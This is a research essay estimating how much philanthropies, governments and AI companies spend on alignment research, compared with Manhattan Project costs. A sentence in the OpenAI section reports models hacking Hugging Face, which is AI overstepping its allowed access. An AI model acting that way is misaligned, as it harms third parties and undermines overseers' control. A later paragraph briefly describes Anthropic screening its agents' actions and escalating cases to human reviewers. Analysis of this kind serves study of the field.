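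GDP share avoids some of these problems because it measures the burden the country accepted. Electricity use suggests a burden of a similar order. Wellerstein cites records found by Cameron Reed that put Oak Ridge's use at about 0.9% of national generation, far below a popular claim of one-seventh. But the GDP figure rises whenever the economy grows, even if building a reactor costs no more than before. The $256 billion is therefore what the US would spend if it gave up the same share of its output again, not an estimate of what the same work would cost. An equal share would not necessarily feel like an equal sacrifice either, since Americans in 1944 had much lower incomes and were already devoting much of the country's output to the war.

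The project was also not subject to the usual checks on government spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding in February 1944, while knowing almost nothing about its purpose. A government with more time or a tighter budget might have paid much less for the same bombs.

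## How much do philanthropies and governments spend on alignment?

Alignment research has many funders, so a total requires adding up their separate figures. The fullest current source is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list kept by Manifund, an online funding platform. The philanthropic figures in its 1 November 2026 edition add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals cover AI safety as a whole. Probably between an eighth and two-fifths of that money goes to alignment research, and governments add some tens of millions of dollars a year.

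| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in old hiring materials |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Stated maximum for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
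| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mostly extrapolations |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

### How firm are the largest entries?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Manifund's figure of $409 million combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure of $351 million for technical AI safety,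 security and training new people, up from $168 million in 2024. The public lists omit a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, that Coefficient announced in July 2026.

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. A hiring notice from Coefficient Giving (2026) that spring mentioned around $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety alone, and it had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. The $1 billion in the table therefore looks realistic, at least as a figure for commitments.

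The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, is much less certain. Manifund extrapolated it from more than $130 million of "AI resilience" grants that the foundation was finalising in June. The programme covers the safety of models, but also biological and cyber defences and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

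Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Estimates of its 2026 giving depend heavily on the method. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated about $350 million by doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November edition instead uses $200 million, which Longview once named as its aim in hiring materials it has since taken down. Longview now publishes no target for 2026 and says only that it expects its giving to be "substantially bigger" than in 2025.

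Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes, which include animal welfare and democracy, so counting the whole sum as AI safety funding overstates its contribution. The 2025 column may also miss some spending because it has no entry for Astralis, a foundation that deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, possibly including some in 2025.

The 2025 total is probably right to within about $100 million, but the 2026 total could easily be wrong by several hundred million.

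### Counting money twice, or too early

Grants often pass through more than one organisation, so adding up each organisation's grants can count the same dollar twice. In 2025, for example, Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) dealt with a similar overlap by removing Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that got about half its money from Open Philanthropy.

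Double counting has only a small effect on the total from Manifund's list. Even if every dollar from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund came from larger funders in the table, the overlap would be $108 million, or 6% of the 2026 total. Longview and Astralis also pass on other people's money, but this causes double counting only if those donors appear elsewhere in the list.

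Adding research groups' income to funders' giving makes the overlap much larger. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments to one research nonprofit from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. These three funders are already in Manifund's table. Another of the nonprofit's funders, the AI Safety Fund, adds an overlap between companies and charities. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, four AI companies paid into that fund, as did several philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn.

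Timing affects the totals more than overlap does. Funders usually count a grant in the year they commit to it, but recipients may spend it over several years. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Kairos, which recruits and supports people entering the field, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. The three commitments total about $188 million, but if the recipients spend the money evenly, annual spending is about $83 million.

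This matters most when funding is rising fast. If every grant in Manifund's table lasted two years, with half spent in each, recipients would spend about $1.2 billion in 2026:

½ × $566 million + ½ × $1,852 million = $1,209 million

That is a third less than the $1.85 billion funders expect to commit. Real grants vary in length, which affects the size of the error but not its direction.

Pledges are even further from actual spending. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Manifund also cites an Inside Philanthropy report on the OpenAI Foundation's giving across all causes. By late September the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. A writer could report any of these sums as the foundation's giving,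 but the largest is about four times the smallest.

The largest figures in circulation are for money that philanthropists hope to spend, so they don't belong in an estimate of current spending. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient, describes dozens of philanthropists who want to deploy tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, some of it as investments rather than grants.

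### How much of it is alignment research?

Coefficient is the best funder to examine, because it is the largest and reports its technical work separately. In the 2025 letter, its chief executive put its grants for technical AI safety at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. That was 45% of Coefficient's total AI safety giving by its own figure, or 38% by Manifund's. The rest paid for work such as policy, security and training.

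Technical AI safety is still broader than alignment research because it includes evaluation, which measures a model's abilities or behavior without changing the model. The online post *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted $28 million of Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical grants by subject and found that 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. The other 32% went to all other subjects, including interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), robustness and forecasting. If the mix was the same in 2025, about $50 million of the $157 million went to technical work other than evaluation, or 12% of the $409 million in Manifund's table.

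The $50 million figure is a low estimate for two reasons. First, the analysis is rough, since its author classified most grants from their names alone, and some evaluations do test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Second, evaluation may well have taken a smaller share of grants in 2025 than in 2024, because technical grants more than tripled. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* contributed to that growth. It invited proposals for improving people's understanding and control of AI, with roughly $40 million to spend over five months and more available for good applications.

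However, $157 million is too high a figure for alignment even if every evaluation counts, because money for a technical organisation also supports its other activities. FAR.AI planned to use its $30 million to hire researchers, start a governance team, train more than 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops, and its announcement does not break down the amount by activity.

Other funders probably spend a smaller share on alignment than Coefficient does. Astralis concentrates on international cooperation and on building up safety work in Asia and Europe, and Macroscopic names only one AI programme, which is AI governance. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million as AI funding, and most of the rest as funding for biosecurity and other causes. Tallinn's priorities within AI include liability laws and speed limits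 on development, so a large part of the $29 million was not for technical research either. Schmidt Sciences is an exception among the smaller funders, because its $10 million in 2025 went to 27 research projects.

### Growth since 2017

Published estimates of AI safety funding have risen more than sixtyfold since 2017, although they do not form a consistent series.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
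|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All AI safety spending, as estimated by the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by the effective altruism movement, as estimated by 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Work to reduce risks from AI, as estimated by Toby Ord |
| 2023 | $80 million | The three main philanthropic funds in McAleese's overview |
| 2025 | $566 million | Manifund's list |

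McAleese collected the first three estimates. Most of the early money came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. The 2023 figure includes $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. McAleese revised the overview in January 2025 and still found an average rise of only about $13 million a year. He defined AI safety narrowly, as research on reducing risks from advanced AI. Manifund's list includes more funders and more kinds of work, which explains some of the jump after 2023.

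Coefficient's own figures avoid most of this problem. Its spending doubled from 2024 to 2025, and will nearly triple in 2026 if it reaches $1 billion. Its technical grants grew by a factor of 3.4 in 2025. The recent growth is real, but it depends heavily on one organisation and its main donors. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Tallinn used to fund these rounds alone.

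Growth was less steady before that. The FTX Future Fund made about $32 million of AI safety grants between February and August 2022, by McAleese's count. It closed that November when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, and recipients had to return some donations. Open Philanthropy's funding for technical work other than evaluation fell by about 80% between 2022 and 2024, according to the *Brief analysis*, even though more people were giving money to AI safety.

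A large gift can also distort the funding total for a single year. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. McAleese left it out of his chart, where it would have dwarfed everything else. The institute's published grants for 2025 total just over $7 million, though it also funds its own work.

*Announcing Trace*, a post about Manifund's database of individual grants, reported $2.8 billion in tracked AI safety funding since 2003, as of August 2026. By November the total was $3.5 billion. The increase may reflect older grants newly added to the database as well as new giving. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some totals for whole funds are guesses, so the database shows who paid whom more reliably than how much went to alignment.

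### What governments add

The clearest example of public funding for alignment is the UK-led Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million and later added £12 million. The first round awarded over £27 million (about $36 million at $1.33 to the pound) to more than 60 research projects, an average of around £450,000 each. Recipients can also get computing resources and advice from the institute's researchers.

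The £27 million came only partly from the British government. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also names Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies as backers. The project's website does not break down their contributions. Adding the £27 million to company and charity totals will therefore count some money twice. The institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants, so the £27 million is not a permanent yearly budget.

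The institute does much more than fund alignment. It grew out of a taskforce for which the UK government announced £100 million in 2023, and much of its work is testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. Testing can reveal problems for alignment researchers to solve, but its purpose is to tell governments and companies how dangerous a model is. Even the institute's full budget would therefore be a poor measure of its alignment spending. A rough estimate can be made from its technical staff, who number over 100. McAleese estimated that a safety researcher at Conjecture, a small British AI company, cost about $300,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, 100 people would cost $30 million a year, and if a third of them worked on alignment, their work would cost $10 million a year.

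In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, also concentrates on testing and standards. It supports AI Forge, a research programme closer to alignment that funds university work on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI. The Defense Department's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run the programme. According to Manifund, a second-round award is about $1.5 million for one year, so ten awards would cost about $15 million. An earlier National Science Foundation programme offered $10 million a year for safety research in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of that money, so this sum too can appear in both public and private totals.

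Canada's contribution is small. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research is putting $1 million into the Alignment Project. It funds four projects at $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. It also runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which now has sixteen projects. If each of those cost $165,000 a year, the programme would spend less than $3 million a year on them.

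The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also backs the Alignment Project. It joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a call for research on the safety of systems with many interacting AIs, with up to $10 million in total from all the funders. The European Union's AI Office is mainly a regulator that oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the cost of enforcing them counts as policy spending rather than alignment spending.

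General science budgets are the hardest part to count. In 2022 the UK announced £117 million for training doctoral students in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one priority alongside health, agriculture, defence and others. The full sum is far larger than the Alignment Project's funding, but leaving it out might miss some students who work on alignment. Professors who study AI reliability on ordinary university salaries are hard to count for the same reason. McAleese thought academic safety research without money from effective altruist donors was worth only about $1 million in a normal year, but his model's range for academic work as a whole was $220,000 to $64 million.

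### A low and a high estimate

These figures put spending on alignment research outside companies at about $90 million to $325 million in 2025. The range for 2026 is $240 million to $810 million, if funders meet their forecasts.

| Spending outside companies ($ million) | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026, low | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies | 70 | 215 | 220 | 700 |
| Governments and universities | 20 | 110 | 20 | 110 |
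| **Total** | **90** | **325** | **240** | **810** |

The low estimate for philanthropies assumes that 12% of all the money in Manifund's list went to alignment. That was Coefficient's share in 2025 if evaluation took up the same fraction of its technical budget as in 2024. The high estimate uses 38%, Coefficient's share for all technical AI safety. Most other funders seem to favour policy and training more than Coefficient does, so the true figure is probably well below the high estimate.

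For governments, the low estimate includes only half of the Alignment Project's $36 million, on the assumption that companies and philanthropies gave the other half. The high estimate includes all $36 million, plus $10 million for the British institute's own researchers and McAleese's upper limit of $64 million for academic work. For lack of better data, both estimates are unchanged for 2026. Neither includes model testing.

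All four totals count money as spent when a funder commits it, which probably overstates the work done in 2026. If grants last two years on average, the philanthropic figures for 2026 fall by about a third, to roughly $145 million and $460 million.

The 12% share, on the other hand, already looks too low for 2026. Coefficient's grants to Resolution and Redwood Research alone come to at least $230 million, nearly all of the low total for the year. Both organisations do technical research, and Resolution's stated purpose is to scale up work on alignment. The 2025 range is narrower and relies mostly on grants already made, so it is safer to compare with other spending.

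## How much do AI companies spend on alignment?

No major AI developer appears to publish a budget for alignment research. The closest substitute comes from Anthropic, which disclosed on 17 September 2026 that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July. Combined with the company's accounts, that suggests safety compute worth roughly $0.7 billion a year. There is no comparable figure for its rivals, so an estimate for the industry depends heavily on assumptions. A reasonable range is $0.5 billion to $6 billion a year.

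### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers measure how much of their research AI itself does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Park (2026) points out in a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, that outsiders previously had no way to check how much of a company's resources went to safety research. Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

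The sample ran from 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The 6% therefore covers more than alignment research, but a narrower range of work than the philanthropic totals for AI safety spending.

For now, the 6% is Anthropic's own figure, which it got by using a classifier to sort its computing jobs into categories. Park explains that an outsider could check the figure by rerunning the classifier on a random sample of jobs, as long as Anthropic also published its definitions. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like this one.

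Work that serves both safety and capability is the hardest to classify. When compute advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and called its figures conservative for that reason, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The company also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that some safety research relies more on human expertise. Infobae adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. A researcher may spend months examining one finished model on a few chips, while a training run uses many thousands. The share of staff working on safety could therefore be well above 6%.

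Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and news reports disagree about what it measures. Infobae, Soni, Business Today and Park's table all describe it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

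The first reading is almost certainly correct. Four accounts support it, and Ghaffary's wording fits it apart from the word "monitoring". No other account matches EconoTimes's version. On the first reading, AI-driven research can have used at most half of the research compute, because 12% of more than half would exceed 6% of the total. The 12% therefore applies to only part of the research, and 6% is the figure to use for the whole.

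### From a share of compute to dollars

Anthropic's public filing of 26 October 2026 for its planned sale of shares makes a rough dollar estimate possible. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million. The remaining $5.93 billion or more paid for training, research and internal use. If safety received 6% of it:

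$5.93 billion × 6% = $0.36 billion for six months, or about $0.7 billion a year

This estimate multiplies a percentage from one week in July by spending from January to June. A developer's use of compute can change a lot from week to week, particularly when a large training run starts or ends. Safety's usual share could be higher than 6% if a large run was under way that week, or lower if Anthropic was between runs.

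The estimate may be too high because the $5.93 billion includes internal use that is not research, such as office staff using Claude. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it divides it, according to Tom's Hardware. If a quarter of the $5.93 billion was not for research, the estimate falls to about $0.5 billion a year. It falls further if evaluations do not count as alignment research.

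Three other considerations suggest that the estimate is too low. If free access cost almost nothing, up to $6.57 billion was left for other uses, which would raise the estimate to nearly $0.8 billion. The 6% also leaves out work that served safety and capability equally. And the cost of research includes researchers' pay as well as compute.

Anthropic's spending on alignment salaries is hard to estimate because the size of its safety teams is not public. The company had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. If 5% of them worked on alignment at $300,000 each, McAleese's figure for Conjecture, their salaries would add $80 million a year. If 10% did, at $1 million each, their salaries would add $530 million. Both percentages are guesses, and leading AI companies may well pay more than Conjecture did.

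The estimate is also for a company whose spending is growing very fast. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, as The Indian Express reported from a draft of the filing. Of that, it spent $2.33 billion in the first half of the year and about $5 billion in the second. Spending then rose 79%, to $8.95 billion, in the first half of 2026. If it rises by the same percentage again in the second half and safety's share stays the same, safety compute will total about $1 billion in 2026. A contract with SpaceXAI will add about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. That is twice the company's average monthly spending on all compute in the first half of 2026.

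Anthropic could have settled much of this by reporting its safety spending to investors, but it did not do so in the September draft, according to The Indian Express. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Mowshowitz read the public version as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to make the costs of safety look manageable in a prospectus and large in a public post about slowing AI development. The 6% figure appeared in the post, and it is low enough that Anthropic probably did not choose its method to make itself look good.

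### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the best-known promise of compute for safety research. In 2023 it pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). These terms are less generous than they first appear, because the 20% did not include compute that OpenAI secured later.

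OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", so the amount would not grow as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute at the time, the pledge was worth 20 units, which would be 5% of its compute once it had 400. The wording also leaves unclear whether the researchers would have all 20 units throughout the four years or receive them in stages.

The team that was meant to use the compute lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that the team never got close to the promised 20%. Other teams at OpenAI continued to work on safety, so spending did not fall to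 zero. But the pledge is poor evidence of what OpenAI spent even in 2023 and 2024, and it is less reliable still for current spending.

Judging by staff numbers, the effort in that period was small. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the company's group working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. If each person cost $300,000 a year, a group of 30 would have cost $9 million a year before compute. This estimate probably leaves out many staff who worked on the safety of current products.

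OpenAI's more recent statements are mostly about its safety practices. According to Soni, it said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Ghaffary reports that it had also paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such a pause can be expensive, because chips may stand idle and products arrive later, but the cost would not normally appear in a research budget. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are separate from the company's spending and belong with philanthropic funding.

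### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has several teams working on alignment. Some of their researchers wrote in August 2024 that their group had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year. These growth rates do not show how much the group spends, and they are now two years old. Google DeepMind is also one of several funders of the $10 million call for research on interacting AIs.

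Less is public about Meta and xAI. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe, as Ghaffary reported. His comment was about how to check models and gives little idea of what Meta spends on aligning them. xAI's spending on alignment is unknown.

Some analysts look at what companies publish, since papers are easier to count than money. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a clear fall in safety's share of Anthropic's publications. It suggests that the company's reputation for safety comes mostly from around 2023, but also that the share may have fallen simply because Anthropic's capability teams began to publish more. Publications are a weak guide to spending because one paper may need a single researcher and a laptop while another needs thousands of chips, and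 because companies have commercial reasons to keep some research private.

### Work that is both safety and capability

The estimate for any of these companies depends on what counts as alignment, because some work serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training from human feedback is the standard example. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it in 2017 to teach machines goals that are hard to write down, and companies now use it to improve their products. Much of the work on reliability also serves both purposes. For example, training a model not to invent legal citations makes it behave more as its developer intended and makes it easier to sell to law firms.

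If alignment is defined by its effect, it includes all training that makes a model follow its developer's intentions, even work that a company would have done for profit anyway. It can also be defined by its purpose, to include only work done mainly to prevent harm or loss of control. The second definition gives a better idea of how much extra effort goes into the problem, but it relies on companies' own descriptions of their motives, and many projects have several.

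The choice of what counts as alignment can matter more than any other part of the estimate. Suppose a company spends 6% of its research compute on work that is clearly for safety and another 20% on making models helpful and reliable. Its alignment share is 6% if none of the second category counts, 16% if half does and 26% if all of it does. For Anthropic, whose non-customer compute is about $11.9 billion a year, those shares would be $0.7 billion, $1.9 billion and $3.1 billion. The 20% is invented, because Anthropic has not published a figure for such work.

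Research done purely for safety can later improve capability. For example, a method for finding why a model gives dishonest answers might help engineers fix its mistakes in arithmetic. Gan treats this as a separate problem from telling safety research and capability research apart, because even a label that was correct at the time of the experiment would not show how people later used the result.

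Anthropic also spends money on monitoring its AI agents for safety, but most of this is routine operation rather than research. In August 2026, it had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers, according to Business Today. It is unclear whether the 6% includes any of the compute for this screening.

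Several researchers have proposed common rules for such cases, mainly so that governments or companies could limit capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Westover and Sheffield would rather label harmless work as capability than let capability work escape a limit. Anthropic also leans towards counting evenly balanced work as capability. This makes sense for limiting capability research, but it lowers estimates of alignment spending.

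Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each job's chip-hours and details such as its purpose and model, then publish totals by category. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the totals would be accurate enough to reveal a large shift away from capability research, but the possible error would be at least as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

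### A low and a high figure for the industry

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes hundreds of billions of dollars a year in capital spending on AI computing infrastructure, but the developers of the most advanced models use less than half of the computing power. Applying 6% to all spending on AI computing would therefore be a mistake. The estimate below instead starts with Anthropic and makes an explicit assumption about the other developers.

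| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute not used for customers, per year | $11.9 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Portion used for AI research and development | Half | All |
| Alignment's share of that portion | 3% | 12% |
| Anthropic's alignment compute | $0.18 billion | $1.42 billion |
| Anthropic's alignment staff | $0.08 billion | $0.53 billion |
| **Anthropic, total** | **$0.26 billion** | **$1.95 billion** |
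| All other developers together | Same as Anthropic | Twice Anthropic |
| **Industry, total** | **$0.5 billion** | **$6 billion** |

The low estimate assumes that half of Anthropic's safety compute went to evaluations and other work outside alignment. The high estimate counts all of its safety compute and doubles the share to 12% to allow for work with two purposes. This 12% is an assumption and is unrelated to Anthropic's own 12% figure. Counting all training for helpfulness and reliability could raise the total above $6 billion, but much of that would be ordinary product development.

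The assumption about other developers is the weakest part of the table. OpenAI and Google are large enough to match Anthropic's spending easily, but there is no good evidence that they devote the same share of their research to safety. The high estimate is therefore generous to them. If the other developers together matched Anthropic's $0.7 billion of safety compute, the industry would spend about $1.4 billion a year, excluding salaries.

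These figures are yearly rates based on the first half of 2026, so they should not be compared with philanthropic spending for 2025. They may also overlap slightly with the totals for outside funders because companies contribute to joint funds, but those contributions are tiny compared with the uncertainty about what companies spend on their own research.

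## How large is the gap when like is compared with like?

The Manhattan Project cost anywhere from about 190 times a year's alignment spending to less than a tenth of it, depending on which wartime costs a writer counts and how they convert them. The closest comparison uses only research spending in an average year, as a share of GDP, and puts the wartime figure at between one and ten times the alignment figure.

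### The alignment side

Funders outside companies will spend an estimated $240 million to $810 million on alignment in 2026, and companies are spending $0.5 billion to $6 billion a year. Adding these estimates would count some money twice. Up to 6% of philanthropic grants may pass through two of the funders on Manifund's list. The high estimate for governments also includes about $18 million of the UK-led Alignment Project's funding that probably came from companies and philanthropies.

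| Alignment spending in 2026 ($ billion) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies, governments and universities | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Less money counted twice | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Companies | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| **Total** | **0.7** | **6.8** |

Company spending makes up about two-thirds of the low total and almost nine-tenths of the high one, so every ratio below depends mainly on the company estimates, which have the weakest evidence. A middle figure of $2 billion assumes $0.7 billion of safety compute at Anthropic, another $0.7 billion at all other developers combined, and $0.6 billion for outside funders and company salaries.

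Leaving out companies' spending makes the gap look far larger. The low estimate of spending outside companies in 2025 was $90 million, and the Manhattan Project's total cost, adjusted for consumer price inflation, is almost 400 times that. Counting only grants can therefore easily produce a ratio in the hundreds, even with correct arithmetic.

### Five comparisons

The consumer-price figures below are in 2025 dollars. Another year of inflation would add only about $1 billion to the project's $35 billion. The GDP figures assume US output of $33 trillion, roughly the annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation that quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

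The last three columns show each wartime figure divided by the high, middle and low estimates of alignment spending. A result below 1 means alignment spending is larger.

| Manhattan Project figure | Calculation | ÷ $6.8 billion | ÷ $2 billion | ÷ $0.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cost, consumer prices | $1.89 billion × 18.3 = $35 billion | 5.1 | 18 | 50 |
| Average year, consumer prices | $35 billion ÷ 4 = $8.8 billion | 1.3 | 4.4 | 13 |
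| Peak year, GDP share | 0.41% × $33 trillion = $135 billion | 20 | 68 | 193 |
| Los Alamos, average year, consumer prices | $74.1 million × 18.3 ÷ 3 = $0.45 billion | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Research, average year, GDP share | 9% × 0.23% × $33 trillion = $6.8 billion | 1.0 | 3.4 | 10 |

The common comparison sets the Manhattan Project's whole cost, which covers four years of wartime spending, against one year of alignment funding. Even if alignment funding stayed at $2 billion a year, it would reach the project's $35 billion total in about 17 years.

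**Average year.** Using yearly figures on both sides cuts the ratio to a quarter. The exact dates make little difference. Statista gives spending of $2.19 billion from August 1942 to the end of 1946, or about $9 billion a year in 2025 consumer prices. The Congressional Research Service spreads almost the same sum over five fiscal years, which gives about $8 billion a year. On the high estimate of alignment funding, which is generous, alignment researchers already have nearly as much purchasing power each year as the Manhattan Project had in an average year.

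**Peak year.** The gap is much wider as a share of the economy. Alignment spending is between 0.002% and 0.02% of US GDP, while the Manhattan Project took 0.41% in 1944. Using the middle estimate for alignment, the project's peak share was nearly 70 times as large. Berg and Ho's slightly older conversion puts the peak at $122 billion, which is 18 to 174 times alignment spending.

Comparing the project's wartime peak with 2026 is fair in one way, because 2026 is also the highest year for alignment spending so far. But alignment spending has been growing fast, and nobody knows when it will peak. Using the project's average share of 0.23% gives $76 billion a year, which is 11 to 108 times alignment spending. Even the lowest of these ratios is large, so it seems safe to say that the United States once made a much bigger national effort on the bomb than anyone now makes on alignment.

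Adjusted for consumer prices, the Los Alamos laboratory's entire wartime cost was $1.36 billion, less than the $1.85 billion that philanthropies expect to give for AI safety in 2026 alone. The laboratory's costs cover about three years, since work on the site began in the winter of 1942–43, so the philanthropies expect to give about four times as much per year.

But AI safety is a wider category than alignment. Philanthropic grants for alignment alone come to between $220 million and $700 million, or roughly half to one and a half times Los Alamos's average annual spending. Los Alamos took about 0.011% of US GDP from 1943 to 1945. The same share today would be $3.7 billion a year, which is more than the middle estimate of all alignment spending, including by companies.

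The last comparison uses only the 9% of the Manhattan Project's costs that went to laboratories and research. Some of that money paid for buildings, but it is still a reasonable match because the alignment total includes compute, and the price of compute covers both chips and the buildings that house them.

A peak-year comparison would need yearly costs for each site, which Brookings does not give. If research also made up 9% of spending in 1944, that year's research took a share of GDP equal to about $12 billion today, or 1.8 to 17 times alignment spending. But research may well have peaked at a different time from construction. Using the lower estimate of 3% for research's share would divide the ratio by three, and counting industrial development at the factories would raise it by an unknown amount.

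### Which choices matter most

The results in the table range from 0.07 to 193, so the largest is nearly 3,000 times the smallest. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the others fixed.

| Choice | How much it changes the ratio |
|---|---|
| Whole project or Los Alamos only | 26 times |
| Whole project or the 9% research share | 11 times |
| Low or high alignment estimate | 10 times |
| GDP share or consumer prices | 8 to 9 times |
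| Four-year total or average year | 4 times |
| Alignment or all AI safety | 1.2 to 3.6 times |
| Peak year or average year, as GDP shares | 1.8 times |
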